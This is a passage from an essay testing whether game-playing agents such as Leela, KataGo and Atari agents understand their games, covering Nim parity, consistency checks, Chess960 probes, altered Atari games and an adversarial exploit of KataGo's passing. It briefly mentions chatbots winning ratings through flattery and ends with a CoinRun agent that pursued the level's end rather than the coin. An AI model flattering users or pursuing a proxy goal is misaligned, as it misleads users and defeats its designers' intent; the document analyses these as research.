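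The policy head gives clearer evidence. On seven heaps, its first choice was correct about as often as a random move. On five heaps, it did much better than random. It gave a probability of 97.9% to the winning first move, which takes the whole heap of 9. But with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, it gave 97.4% to taking eight counters from the largest heap, although the only winning move takes seven. More search didn't help. The reported shares of visits imply that the search tried the winning move once in its first 65,536 visits and about nine times in four million.

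At the start of the seven-heap game, the policy head spread its probability almost evenly over the 49 legal moves. After four million visits, the winning moves from 11 to 4 and from 13 to 2 had each received about 1% of the visits or less, below an even share. (The paper lists 9 to 2 as the third winning move, but the rule gives 9 to 6.)

Zhou and Riis call an agent a champion if it wins from the normal starting position and an expert if it finds the best move in every position. The five-heap agent opened the game correctly but was not an expert.

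### Why parity is hard to learn from results

Hiding one heap in Nim can remove all the useful information about who is winning, whereas a chess player who sees only half the board can still make a reasonable guess. Suppose there are seven heaps, and three of the first six are odd. The last binary digit of the nim-sum then depends on whether the seventh heap is odd, and if that heap's size is random, the other six don't help predict it.

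This is a problem for gradual training, which usually works by combining weak clues. A network that uses six of seven heaps predicts the last digit no better than one that uses none.

Self-play adds a second difficulty, because early games are full of mistakes, so their results mislabel many positions. Zhou and Riis cite their earlier finding that even a modest share of wrong labels can reduce a network to guessing parity at random. A network that guesses guides the search poorly, and the search then produces poor targets for the next round of training.

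Two control experiments on the five-heap board tested whether parity was the problem. The first replaced the network with a lookup table and left the rest of the training the same. The table chose the right move about 80% of the time, roughly twice as often as the network's policy head. Self-play was therefore producing useful targets, but the network failed to learn from them.

The second experiment used the same network but gave each player separate heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time to avoid running out of moves, and the agent learned this within ten rounds. This control is less convincing because the new game is easier in every way. A game as intricate as Nim but without parity would be a better comparison.

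The agents also had little training. About 500 rounds of 100 games would be 50,000 games, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million in chess. Zhou and Riis acknowledge that they didn't try every kind of network or setting, and they don't claim that AlphaZero's method can never master Nim.

### Does another network or encoding help?

In a follow-up paper, *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, Riis (2024) made the task easier by writing the heap sizes in binary and training the network on a million positions, each correctly labelled with all its winning moves. The boards had 20 heaps of up to 15 counters.

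A network that received only the current board found a winning move in about 8% of test positions. A random legal move would do nearly as well, since such a board has roughly 150 legal moves and about ten of them win. When the network also received the board as it was before the opponent's last move, its accuracy rose above 99.9%.

The earlier board helps because in all these examples its nim-sum was zero. Suppose a player leaves heaps of 1, 4 and 5, and her opponent reduces 5 to 2. The new nim-sum is the exclusive-or of 5 and 2, which is 7, so she can ignore the heap of 1 when calculating it. Her winning reply is to reduce 4 to 3.

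The network learned even this simpler rule slowly. After 23 passes through the data, it was right 54% of the time, and nearly all its wrong answers were off only in the lowest binary digit. This result comes from a single training run. The rule also helps only a player who is already winning, because it doesn't show how to reach a nim-sum of zero.

Riis also proved that networks with two restrictions can't compute parity on boards of every size. The number of layers is fixed, and a small, fixed number of active inputs is always enough to switch a unit on. The second restriction doesn't apply to ordinary networks, including the ones he trained, and without it a fixed number of layers is enough to compute parity.

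Another solution is to read the heaps one at a time and keep a running nim-sum. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the nim-sum goes from 3 to 7 to 2. Each step is simple, but the number of steps grows with the number of heaps. Riis proved that a recurrent network can do this, but he didn't train one.

The network in the original Nim experiments was already recurrent, so it could in principle have kept a running total. Its failure is therefore better evidence that the rule is hard to learn than that a network can't compute it. Neither paper reports an agent that found the rule through self-play on a large board.

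### Leela and perfect chess endings

Zhou and Riis argue that parity also causes trouble in chess, especially in zugzwang, where a player would be better off not moving. They set up a pawn ending that works like Nim with heaps of 3 and 2, except that a player can take only one or two counters at a time. Leela's policy head gave 50.4% to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one. But the value head put White's chances after the winning move at 90.3%, and the search switched to it within a few visits.

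They also show a game position in which Leela searched more than a million positions without finding a forced mate in five. That failure may have nothing to do with parity. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, describe a composed puzzle in which Leela missed a forced mate after searching 60 million positions. They attribute this to Leela's selective search, in which 92.5% of the positions followed one tempting capture. The mating line involves a sacrifice that looks bad until the search reaches the mate.

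Endgame tablebases allow a much broader test. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, ran Leela on every three- and four-piece position where a wrong move could change the result. They counted a mistake whenever Leela turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Their counts for about 20.6 million four-piece positions give these error rates:

| Network | Without search | With 400 visits |
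|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Fully trained | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

With search, the fully trained engine made about one mistake per 29,000 positions. In endings with a king and pawn against a king, where zugzwang often decides the result, the network made five mistakes in 8,596 positions without search and none with it. So Leela can handle some parity-like problems, although its training may have included enough of these simple endings for it to play them well without a rule.

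The remaining mistakes are more common in rarer situations. Only 3.4% of the positions with a queen against a rook are draws, and the network alone misplayed about 2% of those, compared with 0.15% of the wins. Haque and colleagues also found more mistakes at depths (the number of moves to mate) where the tablebase has fewer positions. They suspect the network had less practice with such positions, but didn't count how often these came up in its training games.

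Search occasionally led to a worse move. In one ending, the policy head ranked the winning pawn move first, but search chose a king move that only draws, because the value head rated the resulting position slightly too high. Search needed more than 2,000 visits to correct the mistake.

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) tested a different version of Leela on endings with up to five pieces. Without search, it misplayed 1.32% of wins and 1.07% of draws. It did worst in endings with a bishop and knight against a pawn, where it misplayed more than 3% of both. Stockfish's network did slightly worse overall, misplaying 1.47% of wins and 1.67% of draws. A search of 400 positions removed most of both engines' mistakes in the four sets where the researchers tried it.

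### KataGo and exact Go endgames

Late in a game of Go, safe stones often divide the board into separate regions. The theory that explains Nim also covers these positions, because a player moves in one region each turn, just as a Nim player takes from one heap. An exact solver can calculate each region's value and combine the values to find the best move on the whole board.

Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, used such a solver to check KataGo on 22 problems from a book on the mathematics of Go endgames. In each problem, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. They also tested versions with clearer borders between the regions and created easier positions by playing out solutions and removing regions.

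| Positions | Number | Network alone | With 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Versions with clearer borders | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfect games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Problems with regions removed | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The percentages are how often KataGo's strong network chose a correct move. The original problems usually have only one or two correct moves, while many of the easier positions have four to ten.

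As Husna and Müller raised the search limit from 100 to 102,400 visits, KataGo's success rate with the strong network first rose and then began to fall. In one problem, KataGo never chose the only winning move, and it put White's chance of winning below 40% whichever move White played. In another, it found a winning move with a short search but switched to a losing one with more search. It also rated the losing moves highly, so its ratings barely separated them from the winning ones.

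In *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, Haque, Husna and colleagues also had KataGo play White against the solver from winning positions. KataGo won 109 of 120 games, while the solver won all 120 when the sides were reversed.

KataGo often chose a simple capture over a slightly more valuable move elsewhere. It frequently kept the win but missed the move that gained the most. In one set of positions, the network alone always chose a winning move but chose the most valuable one only 72.8% of the time. The Hex agent similarly wasted moves by filling dead cells when doing so did no harm.

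These mistakes are weak evidence that KataGo misunderstands territory or capture. Half a point decides the problems, which come from a book by mathematicians, and Husna and Müller didn't test professionals on them. A player could have a good sense of what each region is worth and still add up the small differences wrongly. The results do show that KataGo hasn't learned the exact method and that its search doesn't make up for this.

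### Ladders

Ladders are a better test of understanding, because beginners learn to read them. In a ladder, the attacker leaves a group with one liberty, and the defender extends it to gain another. The attacker then takes one away, and the pattern repeats diagonally across the board. If the path is clear, the group runs into the edge of the board and dies. If one of the defender's stones is in the way, the group can usually connect to it and escape.

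A beginner can follow a ladder in her head, since each side has only one sensible move at each step. But a ladder can run across the whole board, and a single distant stone can reverse the result. A network that evaluates the position in one pass has to relate the stones at one end of the ladder to those at the other, while a search may have to follow the ladder for dozens of moves before the outcome is obvious.

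ELF OpenGo often mishandled ladders, according to *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025). Wang and colleagues report that many other Go programs have the same weakness, especially early in the game. Their account is based largely on discussions with Wu, who fixed the problem in KataGo by writing code that reads ladders and gives the network the answer.

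Wu found that inputs specific to Go significantly sped up KataGo's learning, even though AlphaZero had succeeded without them. Because those inputs include information about ladders, KataGo's skill with ladders is poor evidence that self-play discovers how to read them.

### Missing understanding or a limit on the network?

Plenty of human players also miss the exact rule for Nim, which the mathematician Charles Bouton published in 1901. They still know which moves are legal and that taking the last counter wins. Many also notice that the player to move loses when two equal heaps remain, because the opponent can copy every move. An agent that misses the rule could have this kind of partial understanding, but lack something closer to what Beckmann and Queloz call principled understanding.

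The Nim network read the board in steps, and the full agent also had millions of visits of search. This weakens the objection that the test is unfair because even a person who knows the rule has to work through the columns to find the nim-sum of seven heaps. Networks can also learn exact arithmetic. The small transformer that Beckmann and Queloz describe learned addition modulo 113, but it had correct answers to learn from, which an agent learning Nim through self-play does not.

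So the agent's failure at Nim probably comes more from its training than from its network. That would explain why the agent hasn't learned the rule, but it still hasn't learned it, just as a pupil who can't do long division because he was badly taught still can't do it.

The ladder errors seem to me the strongest evidence of missing understanding here. Reading a ladder only requires repeating one simple step, not discovering any hidden mathematics, yet ELF OpenGo couldn't do it reliably even though it played Go at a superhuman level.

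## Does the skill survive changed positions and changed rules?

A Go player who knows why two eyes save a group can recognise a safe group in any corner of the board without practising each corner. Someone who knows the nim-sum can use it with any number of heaps. Researchers can therefore test whether an agent has learned a principle by changing something the principle doesn't depend on.

Some changes to a game don't affect the correct answer. If White and Black swap setups in a chess position and the turn passes to the other side, the player to move has the same chances as before. An engine that evaluates the two positions differently must be wrong about at least one of them, even if nobody knows which. Other changes, such as shuffling the pieces' starting squares in chess or stopping the traffic in a video game, can change the best move. If an agent does worse after one of these changes,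 it may not have learned a general principle, or the new task may be harder.

### Equivalent chess positions

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested Leela with four rules:

- Colour swap: if the two sides trade setups, the evaluation for the player to move should stay the same.
- Rotation or reflection: if there are no pawns and nobody can castle, turning or reflecting the board should change nothing.
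- Forced move: if a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the evaluation.
- Recommended move: if Leela plays the move it rates best, its evaluation should hardly change.

The second rule excludes pawns because they move in only one direction, and castling because it needs the king and rook on particular squares. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that reflecting a position in which a player can still castle changes which moves are legal.

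Fluri and colleagues used middlegame positions from master games for three of the rules. For rotations and reflections, they generated random positions with eight pieces. Leela used 400 search visits for each evaluation and scored positions on the usual scale from −1 to +1. If the chance of a draw stays the same, a difference of 0.5 equals 25 percentage points in the chance of winning.

| Change | Positions | Differ by more than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
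|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Colour swap | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

Large errors are rare, but they occurred in about 180 of 200,000 positions (0.09%). In the worst examples from Fluri and colleagues, rotating or reflecting the board changed a player's estimated chance of winning by up to 69 percentage points. In a position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move gave White a chance to checkmate.

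The rows are not directly comparable. For rotations and reflections, the researchers compared each position with seven transformed copies and recorded the largest difference, which gave Leela more chances to fail. The colour swap is the easiest test because Leela, like AlphaZero, receives the board from the viewpoint of the player to move, so the swap barely changes its input. Leela's near-perfect result on that test probably comes more from this design than from anything it learned.

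More search made Leela more consistent. The next table shows how often its evaluation changed after its own recommended move.

| Visits | Differ by more than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.03% | Under 0.01% |

Increasing the search from one visit to 400 removed about 99% of the differences above 0.5. Another eightfold increase cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold, a decline that Fluri and colleagues consider slow. But this check partly tests search depth, because the search after Leela's move starts one move further on and may reach something the old one could not. Rotating the board adds no new information, so disagreement there is harder to excuse.

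Random sampling also understates how many failures exist. Fluri and colleagues wrote a program that starts from 1,000 random positions and keeps those where Leela's evaluation changes most when the board is turned by 180 degrees. It then mixes and slightly alters these positions, and repeats the process for up to 20 rounds. With Leela at 1,600 visits, the two evaluations differed by more than 0.5 in between 0.2% and 0.5% of the positions the program examined, compared with 0.05% of random ones.

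Stockfish broke all four rules too. Much of its consistency also seems to come from search. Fluri and colleagues adjusted two versions of Stockfish to match Leela's strength. The version with a hand-written evaluation had to search far more positions than the version with a neural network, and it made fewer large errors. It lost this advantage when they limited it to the same number of positions. According to Hu and colleagues, a later replication found that Stockfish became much more consistent when it searched deeper, and that for each position the differences disappeared beyond a certain depth.

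General-purpose language models do far worse than Leela. Hu and colleagues asked six of them, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to evaluate 500 positions and their rotated copies. Each model's two evaluations were within three pawns of each other for at most 10.6% of the pairs, and the models often declared the rotated positions illegal.

Fluri and colleagues say that a chess novice could recognise Leela's errors, but the novice would see both boards side by side, while Leela evaluates each one separately. A grandmaster who judged a position in the morning and its rotated copy in the afternoon might also contradict herself, and the study didn't test people this way. A perfect result wouldn't prove much by itself either. AlphaGo Zero's developers trained it on rotated and reflected copies of its Go positions, so that training alone could have let it pass a similar test.

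### Chess concepts after a shuffled start

The chess variant Chess960 shuffles the pieces behind the pawns into one of 960 starting positions, which makes memorised openings useless. The pieces move as usual, and ideas such as controlling the centre still apply, but the starting positions differ in how much they favour White. In *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025), Stockfish rates the standard start as worth 0.28 pawns to White, at the 37th percentile of the 960, and one arrangement slightly favours Black. An engine should therefore evaluate these positions differently, so researchers need something other than a comparison of evaluations to tell whether it has kept its concepts.

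In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov and colleagues used probes to study a grandmaster-level transformer with 270 million parameters that plays without search. It learned from Stockfish's judgements, whereas AlphaZero learned from self-play. The researchers took standard positions from an existing test collection and had experts label 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six concepts. They trained three types of probe on the standard positions and tested them on both sets. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the probes lost on Chess960.

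| Concept | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the centre | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| Advancing the queenside pawns | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| Advancing the kingside pawns | 6.1 | 8.8 |
| Open files and diagonals | 6.4 | 9.5 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 9.3 | 11.1 |
| Knight outposts (secure squares for an advanced knight) | 9.2 | 11.7 |

The paper's results don't support the "10-20%" drop across all methods reported in its abstract. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 points across the 18 comparisons. Only four show a loss of ten points or more, and none reaches 12. Even as a share of the original accuracy, the losses range only from about 2% to 15%.

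Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the model relies on memorised patterns. But the probes, like the model, learned only from standard chess, so they could do worse on Chess960 even if the network represents knight outposts, for example, equally well in both games. This would happen if the standard examples shared some irrelevant feature, such as a typical pawn structure, and a probe relied on it. The two sets of positions also came from different experts, who may have applied the labels differently.

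Training the probes on Chess960 positions should remove part of this problem. When the researchers did so, the most accurate type of probe scored between 66% and 76%, about the same as or worse than after training on standard chess. This could mean the network represents the concepts less clearly in Chess960, but 240 positions are very few for training a probe, so the result is inconclusive.

The researchers also found that concepts became harder to read in deeper layers, with accuracy typically falling from 70–85% in the early layers they tested to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. They describe the later representations as "alien". The decline also occurs in standard chess, so it isn't a sign that the network failed to adapt. The Hex agent's last layers seemed to hold mainly what mattered for the next move, and the same may be true of this network.

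### How well the transformer plays Chess960

Lomasov and colleagues state that the transformer drops from a rating of 2,750 in standard chess to nearly amateur level in Chess960, but they don't measure this themselves. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár trained a model of the same size to copy Stockfish's best moves and tested it on several kinds of unfamiliar board. They didn't restrict it to legal moves.

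All the model's moves were legal on ordinary test positions, and 96.45% were legal on the 959 non-standard Chess960 starting positions. On the Chess960 positions, it chose Stockfish's top move 22.7% of the time and one of Stockfish's top three 52.2% of the time. Choosing at random from the 20 or so legal moves in each position would match those about 5% and 15% of the time. The model had evidently learned something about good opening moves that doesn't depend on the usual arrangement of the pieces.

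In a stranger test, White had 2 to 4 rooks and 3 to 15 knights against a lone king. The model still made legal moves 90.2% of the time, but it matched Stockfish's top move in only 2% of positions. Its ability to make legal moves carried over to these positions much better than its ability to choose good ones.

In full games of Chess960, Mészáros and colleagues found that the model adapted its strategy in some basic ways but was weaker than engines that search. The gap was smaller against Lichess users. Search helps with a changed start because it calculates consequences from the current position. An AlphaZero-type agent would have this advantage even if its network had seen only standard games, so results for a transformer without search probably exaggerate how much skill such an agent would lose.

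Engines can also learn Chess960 directly. Hu and colleagues cite work by Schultz and colleagues, whose language models play both standard chess and Chess960 and become stronger at both when combined with search. A clean comparison would require training one copy of a network on standard games and another on Chess960 games, then testing each copy on both. None of these studies does that, so it is unknown how much of the weakness comes from lack of practice.

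### Altered Atari games

Agents that learn Atari video games from the screen and the score have surpassed human results in all the standard games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered these games by changing values in the games' memory, mostly to make them easier. They then tested agents trained only on the originals. The table gives typical scores before and after a change for agents trained with three well-known algorithms.

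| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Boxing: the agent's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Star Gunner: flying enemies stand still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

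Pong is the clearest example of what can go wrong. The computer opponent moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. Many agents learned to judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, and they missed the ball once that paddle stopped moving. Earlier maps of which parts of the screen influenced an agent did not reveal this shortcut, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible.

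In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a road. The PPO agent scored 8 when the cars stopped where they were and 39 when they stopped at the edge of the screen. IMPALA showed the opposite pattern, scoring 35 and 11. An agent can therefore do well on one simplified version of a game and badly on another that looks almost the same to a person, so any single altered game is a poor test.

The Boxing failure seems to be more a problem of vision than of boxing skill. When the researchers gave a PPO agent a version of the screen that showed only the objects, the colour change lowered its score from 94 to 80, instead of to −1 as before. This approach helped less when the changes affected how a game works, and agents that received information about objects still did much worse in most of those games.

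For comparison, about 130 people each practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played an altered version for 15. Their average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it replaced the maze. Most agents' scores fell heavily in most of the games. IMPALA held up better than the other algorithms but still lost more than half its score in ten games.

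The comparison favours people in several ways. They always played the altered game last, so practice may have raised their scores. They could also learn during those 15 minutes, while the agents' networks were frozen. And Blüml and colleagues chose these 15 changes partly because most agents did badly on them, so the results don't measure how often agents fail in general. These factors make the overall gap look larger than it probably is, but they don't explain why an agent that had mastered Freeway scored zero with the traffic stopped.

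A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. The team rebuilt more than 45 Atari games so that people could alter them more thoroughly, for instance by moving the ladders in Kangaroo. They trained PPO agents on 15 of the rebuilt games and tested them on altered versions. Scores mostly fell and rarely rose.

### Was the agent ever asked to learn the wider game?

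A defender of these agents could reply that they learned what their training rewarded. In every training game of Pong, the opponent's paddle followed the ball, so watching the paddle worked and the agent was never penalized for relying on it. People start with years of experience with balls, roads and other games, so they already know, for example, that a parked car will stay where it is.

Conventional engines have similar limits. In Horde, a chess variant, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. Standard Stockfish can't play it because it is built to play for checkmate, so Mészáros and colleagues used a version adapted for variants. Few people would conclude from this that Stockfish understands ordinary chess poorly.

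The reply is convincing for Horde, where the aim of the game has changed. It doesn't work for Leela's rotated boards, which are legal positions in the game Leela trained on. Freeway with stopped cars falls in between, because the agent never practised it, but the controls and the aim are the same and the main danger is gone. An agent that had learned to cross whenever the way was clear would have had little new to learn. Kangaroo is less clear, because agents earned points by punching monkeys. An agent that stops scoring when the monkeys disappear may have learned a different goal from the one its designers intended.

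Training an agent on many versions of a game and testing it on new ones would answer the defender more directly. Delfosse and colleagues report that their system can train a PPO agent on 100 million steps of a game in under an hour, which makes such an experiment practical. If the agent still failed on simple new versions, lack of variety in its training would be a much weaker explanation.

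## Does the agent grasp the point of the game or only its training signal?

A Go player who gives up a safe group to win the game shows that she knows what safety is for. AlphaZero-type agents also sacrifice stones and pieces to win, but their training rewards them for winning. They train on the same result that decides a match between people.

Most tasks have no such result to train on. A company that wants a helpful chatbot has to reward something it can measure, such as users' ratings, and a chatbot can get good ratings by flattering people. In chess and Go, the training signal is the result of the game, so an agent that does well on the signal also does well at the game. But the signal doesn't reflect the margin of victory, it depends on a computer's way of scoring, and it comes from games the agent plays against a copy of itself.

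### Winning by one point or by twenty

Commentators noticed that AlphaGo played "slack" moves late in games it was winning, which seemed to give away points for nothing. In his interview with the Go teacher Nate Morse, Lantz recalls the usual explanation that AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning, regardless of the margin.

Suppose move A wins by 1 point 95% of the time and move B wins by 20 points 90% of the time. With a win scored as +1 and a loss as −1, A is worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 and B is worth 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, so AlphaGo plays A. If each move loses by the same margin as it wins, A gains 0.9 points on average and B gains 16. A player who maximized average margin would choose B and lose twice as often.

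People use the points margin as a stand-in for their chance of winning, which they can't calculate. Morse told Lantz that he would use the win rate if he could work it out during a game. AlphaGo didn't use the margin, so its slack moves aren't a sign that it missed the point of Go. They are only weak evidence that it grasped the point, though, because its training signal never included the margin. Some slack moves may not even have made the win safer, just as the Hex agent gained nothing by filling dead cells.

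KataGo does care about points. In Wu's original paper, its search maximises the average of

r + c × (2/π) × arctan((m − m₀) ÷ b)

where r is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, m is the final margin, m₀ is the margin that the network expects when the search begins, and b is the width of the board. The constant c sets how much points matter. The arctangent flattens out, so each extra point counts for less. On a 19 by 19 board with c at 0.5, the first 19 points above the expected margin add 0.25, and the next 19 add only about 0.10.

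If KataGo expects to win by 1 point before it considers A and B, the formula gives these values:

| How the agent values a move | Move A | Move B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result only | 0.90 | 0.80 | A |
| Result and score, c = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.84 | A |
| Result and score, c = 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.00 | B |

The choice changes when c is about 0.25. Morse says KataGo no longer plays slack moves, because it tries to win by a few more points than it needs. This departs slightly from the aim of Go, in which a win by half a point counts as much as a win by 20. Wu did this deliberately, to make KataGo more useful for analysing games and for handicap play. So whether an engine plays slack moves depends largely on a number its developer chose, not on what the network has learned.

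How an agent adapts to being ahead or behind is more informative. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains that a player needs to know who is leading to decide whether to play aggressively or cautiously in one corner. Unlike AlphaZero's network, KataGo's can combine information from the whole board within a single layer, and Wu found that this made it much stronger. This suggests that KataGo's local decisions depend on the wider game. But it could also have helped in other ways, such as in ko fights, where players repeatedly recapture a stone and need threats elsewhere.

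### Passing before the game is won

The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained exploited a difference between how computers and people finish a game of Go. It claimed one corner, where KataGo had no stones, and scattered a few stones through the much larger area that KataGo surrounded. A human opponent would have called those stones dead. KataGo passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too.

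The researchers scored these games by KataGo's version of the Tromp–Taylor rules, with a komi of 6.5 points. An empty area counts for a player only if it touches no enemy stones. The scoring program first removes enemy stones from any area whose surrounding groups would survive even if their owner passed every turn. KataGo's groups did not yet meet that standard, so the adversary's scattered stones stayed on the board. KataGo therefore got no points for the empty area around them, while the adversary got full credit for its corner.

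The adversary beat KataGo in 1,047 of 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took about 92,000 games and 20.4 days of computing on a V100 graphics processor, 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary still lost to human amateurs.

Go players could fairly object that KataGo had won these games, because people would have removed the scattered stones before counting. On this view, the adversary exploited a formality that no Go player would recognise as part of the game, and KataGo passed because it was playing as people do.

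Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it had been trained on and set to use. The researchers had turned off its optional features for human-style play, including one that encourages it to pass when the game is nearly over. Training varied the rules from game to game and gave them to the network as an input. According to Wu, the rules it lost under and their close variants made up between a few percent and 20% of the training data, more than any other set.

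This counters the claim that KataGo was following human custom, but it doesn't show that KataGo misjudged the scattered stones. It could have captured them first without losing points, because these rules don't penalize extra moves inside one's own territory. Some of the other rules it trained under do, which may have taught the network to pass early. A person who knew which rules applied would capture the stones before passing. The network was given that information too but apparently made too little use of it, much as it failed to account for the version of superko in force when it lost to the gift attack.

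A little search removes most of the problem, because it lets KataGo simulate a pass and the opponent's pass in reply, then score the board exactly. The adversary's win rate fell to about 15% when KataGo used 8 visits a move. An adversary that simulated KataGo's search won 88% of games at 8 visits, but only 8% at 16. The error therefore comes from the network alone, and the superhuman engine, which adds search, hardly ever makes it.

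The researchers responded by forbidding KataGo to pass while it had any legal move outside territory that was already completely safe. The adversary then lost all 1,000 of its test games, and KataGo played about as well as before. But the ban caused a new mistake in seki, a standoff in which whoever moves first loses stones. In one such position, KataGo normally passes and wins by 8.5 points. With the ban, it had to play into the standoff and lost by 25.5 points. Another adversary learned to set up these positions. Deciding when to pass requires judging whether any move still helps, and the ban replaced that judgement with a rule that is usually right.

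### Shin Jinseo's match with KataGo

Shin Jinseo played a handicap match against KataGo in Seoul in July 2026, ten years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. His two stones gave him a lead of about 18.5 points. According to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, he resigned the first game after 245 moves, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

Shin had five hours a game, plus 30 seconds a move after that. KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds, in which it could reportedly examine about 26,000 variations, and it didn't compute during Shin's turns. Its handicap mode was also off, so it played as if Shin were as strong as itself. Wu, posting on a Go forum as lightvector, says he trained that mode on games in which one side searched more than the other, so that the side with more search learned to play against a weaker opponent. After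 this training, KataGo stopped invading all four corners at the start of handicap games, perhaps because those invasions settle the position too early.

Shin's plan depended on knowing his opponent. Before the match, he put his chances below 10% if a game turned into a fight and at 60 to 70% if he could reach the endgame, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo*. KataGo upset the plan in the first game with an early move that approached a corner from an unusual distance. Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, quotes Shin as saying that the move may have lost KataGo a point but made a month of preparation useless. Morse says that Shin thought KataGo was trying to exploit him, so he played too defensively and then overcorrected. The move would have been good psychology from a human opponent, but KataGo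 had no information about Shin's preparation, so the effect was luck.

In the second game, Shin steered into one of the longest joseki. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that he and KataGo played its 53 moves in about five minutes. The sequence settled about a quarter of the board, which suited Shin because a player who is ahead wants fewer places to lose the lead. Professionals have studied this joseki for years with engines, including KataGo.

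Morse explains KataGo's cooperation by saying that it expected the sequence to be too hard for its opponent, because it had no information that the opponent was a person with a good memory. This probably overstates how much KataGo planned, since it had no separate model of its opponent. A simpler explanation is that in self-play, the player who is behind catches up more often from complicated positions, so the network rates those positions higher for that player. On either explanation, KataGo played as if Shin still had to find each of the 53 moves, although Shin had memorised them.

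The sequence alone didn't win the game. Shin later cut a large white group in two, a move that secured his lead, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. Morse thinks KataGo could have won this game with its handicap mode on.

The scores support Morse's view that the ring attack played no part in the match. KataGo gained about 14 points on Shin in the second game and 7 in the third, so it outplayed him both times but not by enough to overcome his head start. Against the ring attack, KataGo loses a huge lead in a single capture, and that never happened in the match.

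Morse also says that Shin deliberately gave up some of those 7 points in the third game to keep the position simple. Shin played these slack moves because he understood that half a point would be enough to win.

Afterwards, Shin told reporters that KataGo's weakness was being too perfect. "Even when it is behind, it doesn't take desperate risks," he said, according to The Korea Times. A desperate move usually sets a trap that fails against the right reply, and KataGo's search predicts that the opponent will find that reply.

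The score term may also have discouraged risks. Suppose KataGo is 10 points behind and has two choices. A quiet move wins by a point 1% of the time and otherwise loses by 10. A gamble wins by a point 3% of the time and otherwise loses by 40. If only the result counts, the gamble is better, with a value of −0.94 against −0.98 for the quiet move. With c at 0.5, the gamble's value falls to about −1.25, while the quiet move's stays at about −0.98. KataGo would then choose the quiet move to avoid a larger loss in a game it was almost certain to lose, although a loss by 40 points counted the same in this match as a loss by 10.

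In an even game of Go, one could reasonably say that the point is to find the best move, whoever the opponent is. But a player who starts 18 points behind has no move that wins against perfect play, so she can win only by getting her opponent to make mistakes. Human teachers do this in every handicap game. KataGo can do some of it too, but only if a person switches on the right mode.

The match had only three games, and Shin said he couldn't be confident of consistently beating KataGo with a two-stone handicap. The match is better evidence of how KataGo chooses its moves than of how much stronger it is than Shin.

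### Agents that learned a different goal

KataGo's mistakes so far all occur while it is trying to win. In other games, researchers have found agents that learned to pursue a goal other than winning. The best-known case, published in 2022, involves CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully. It had learned to reach the end of the level instead of the coin.

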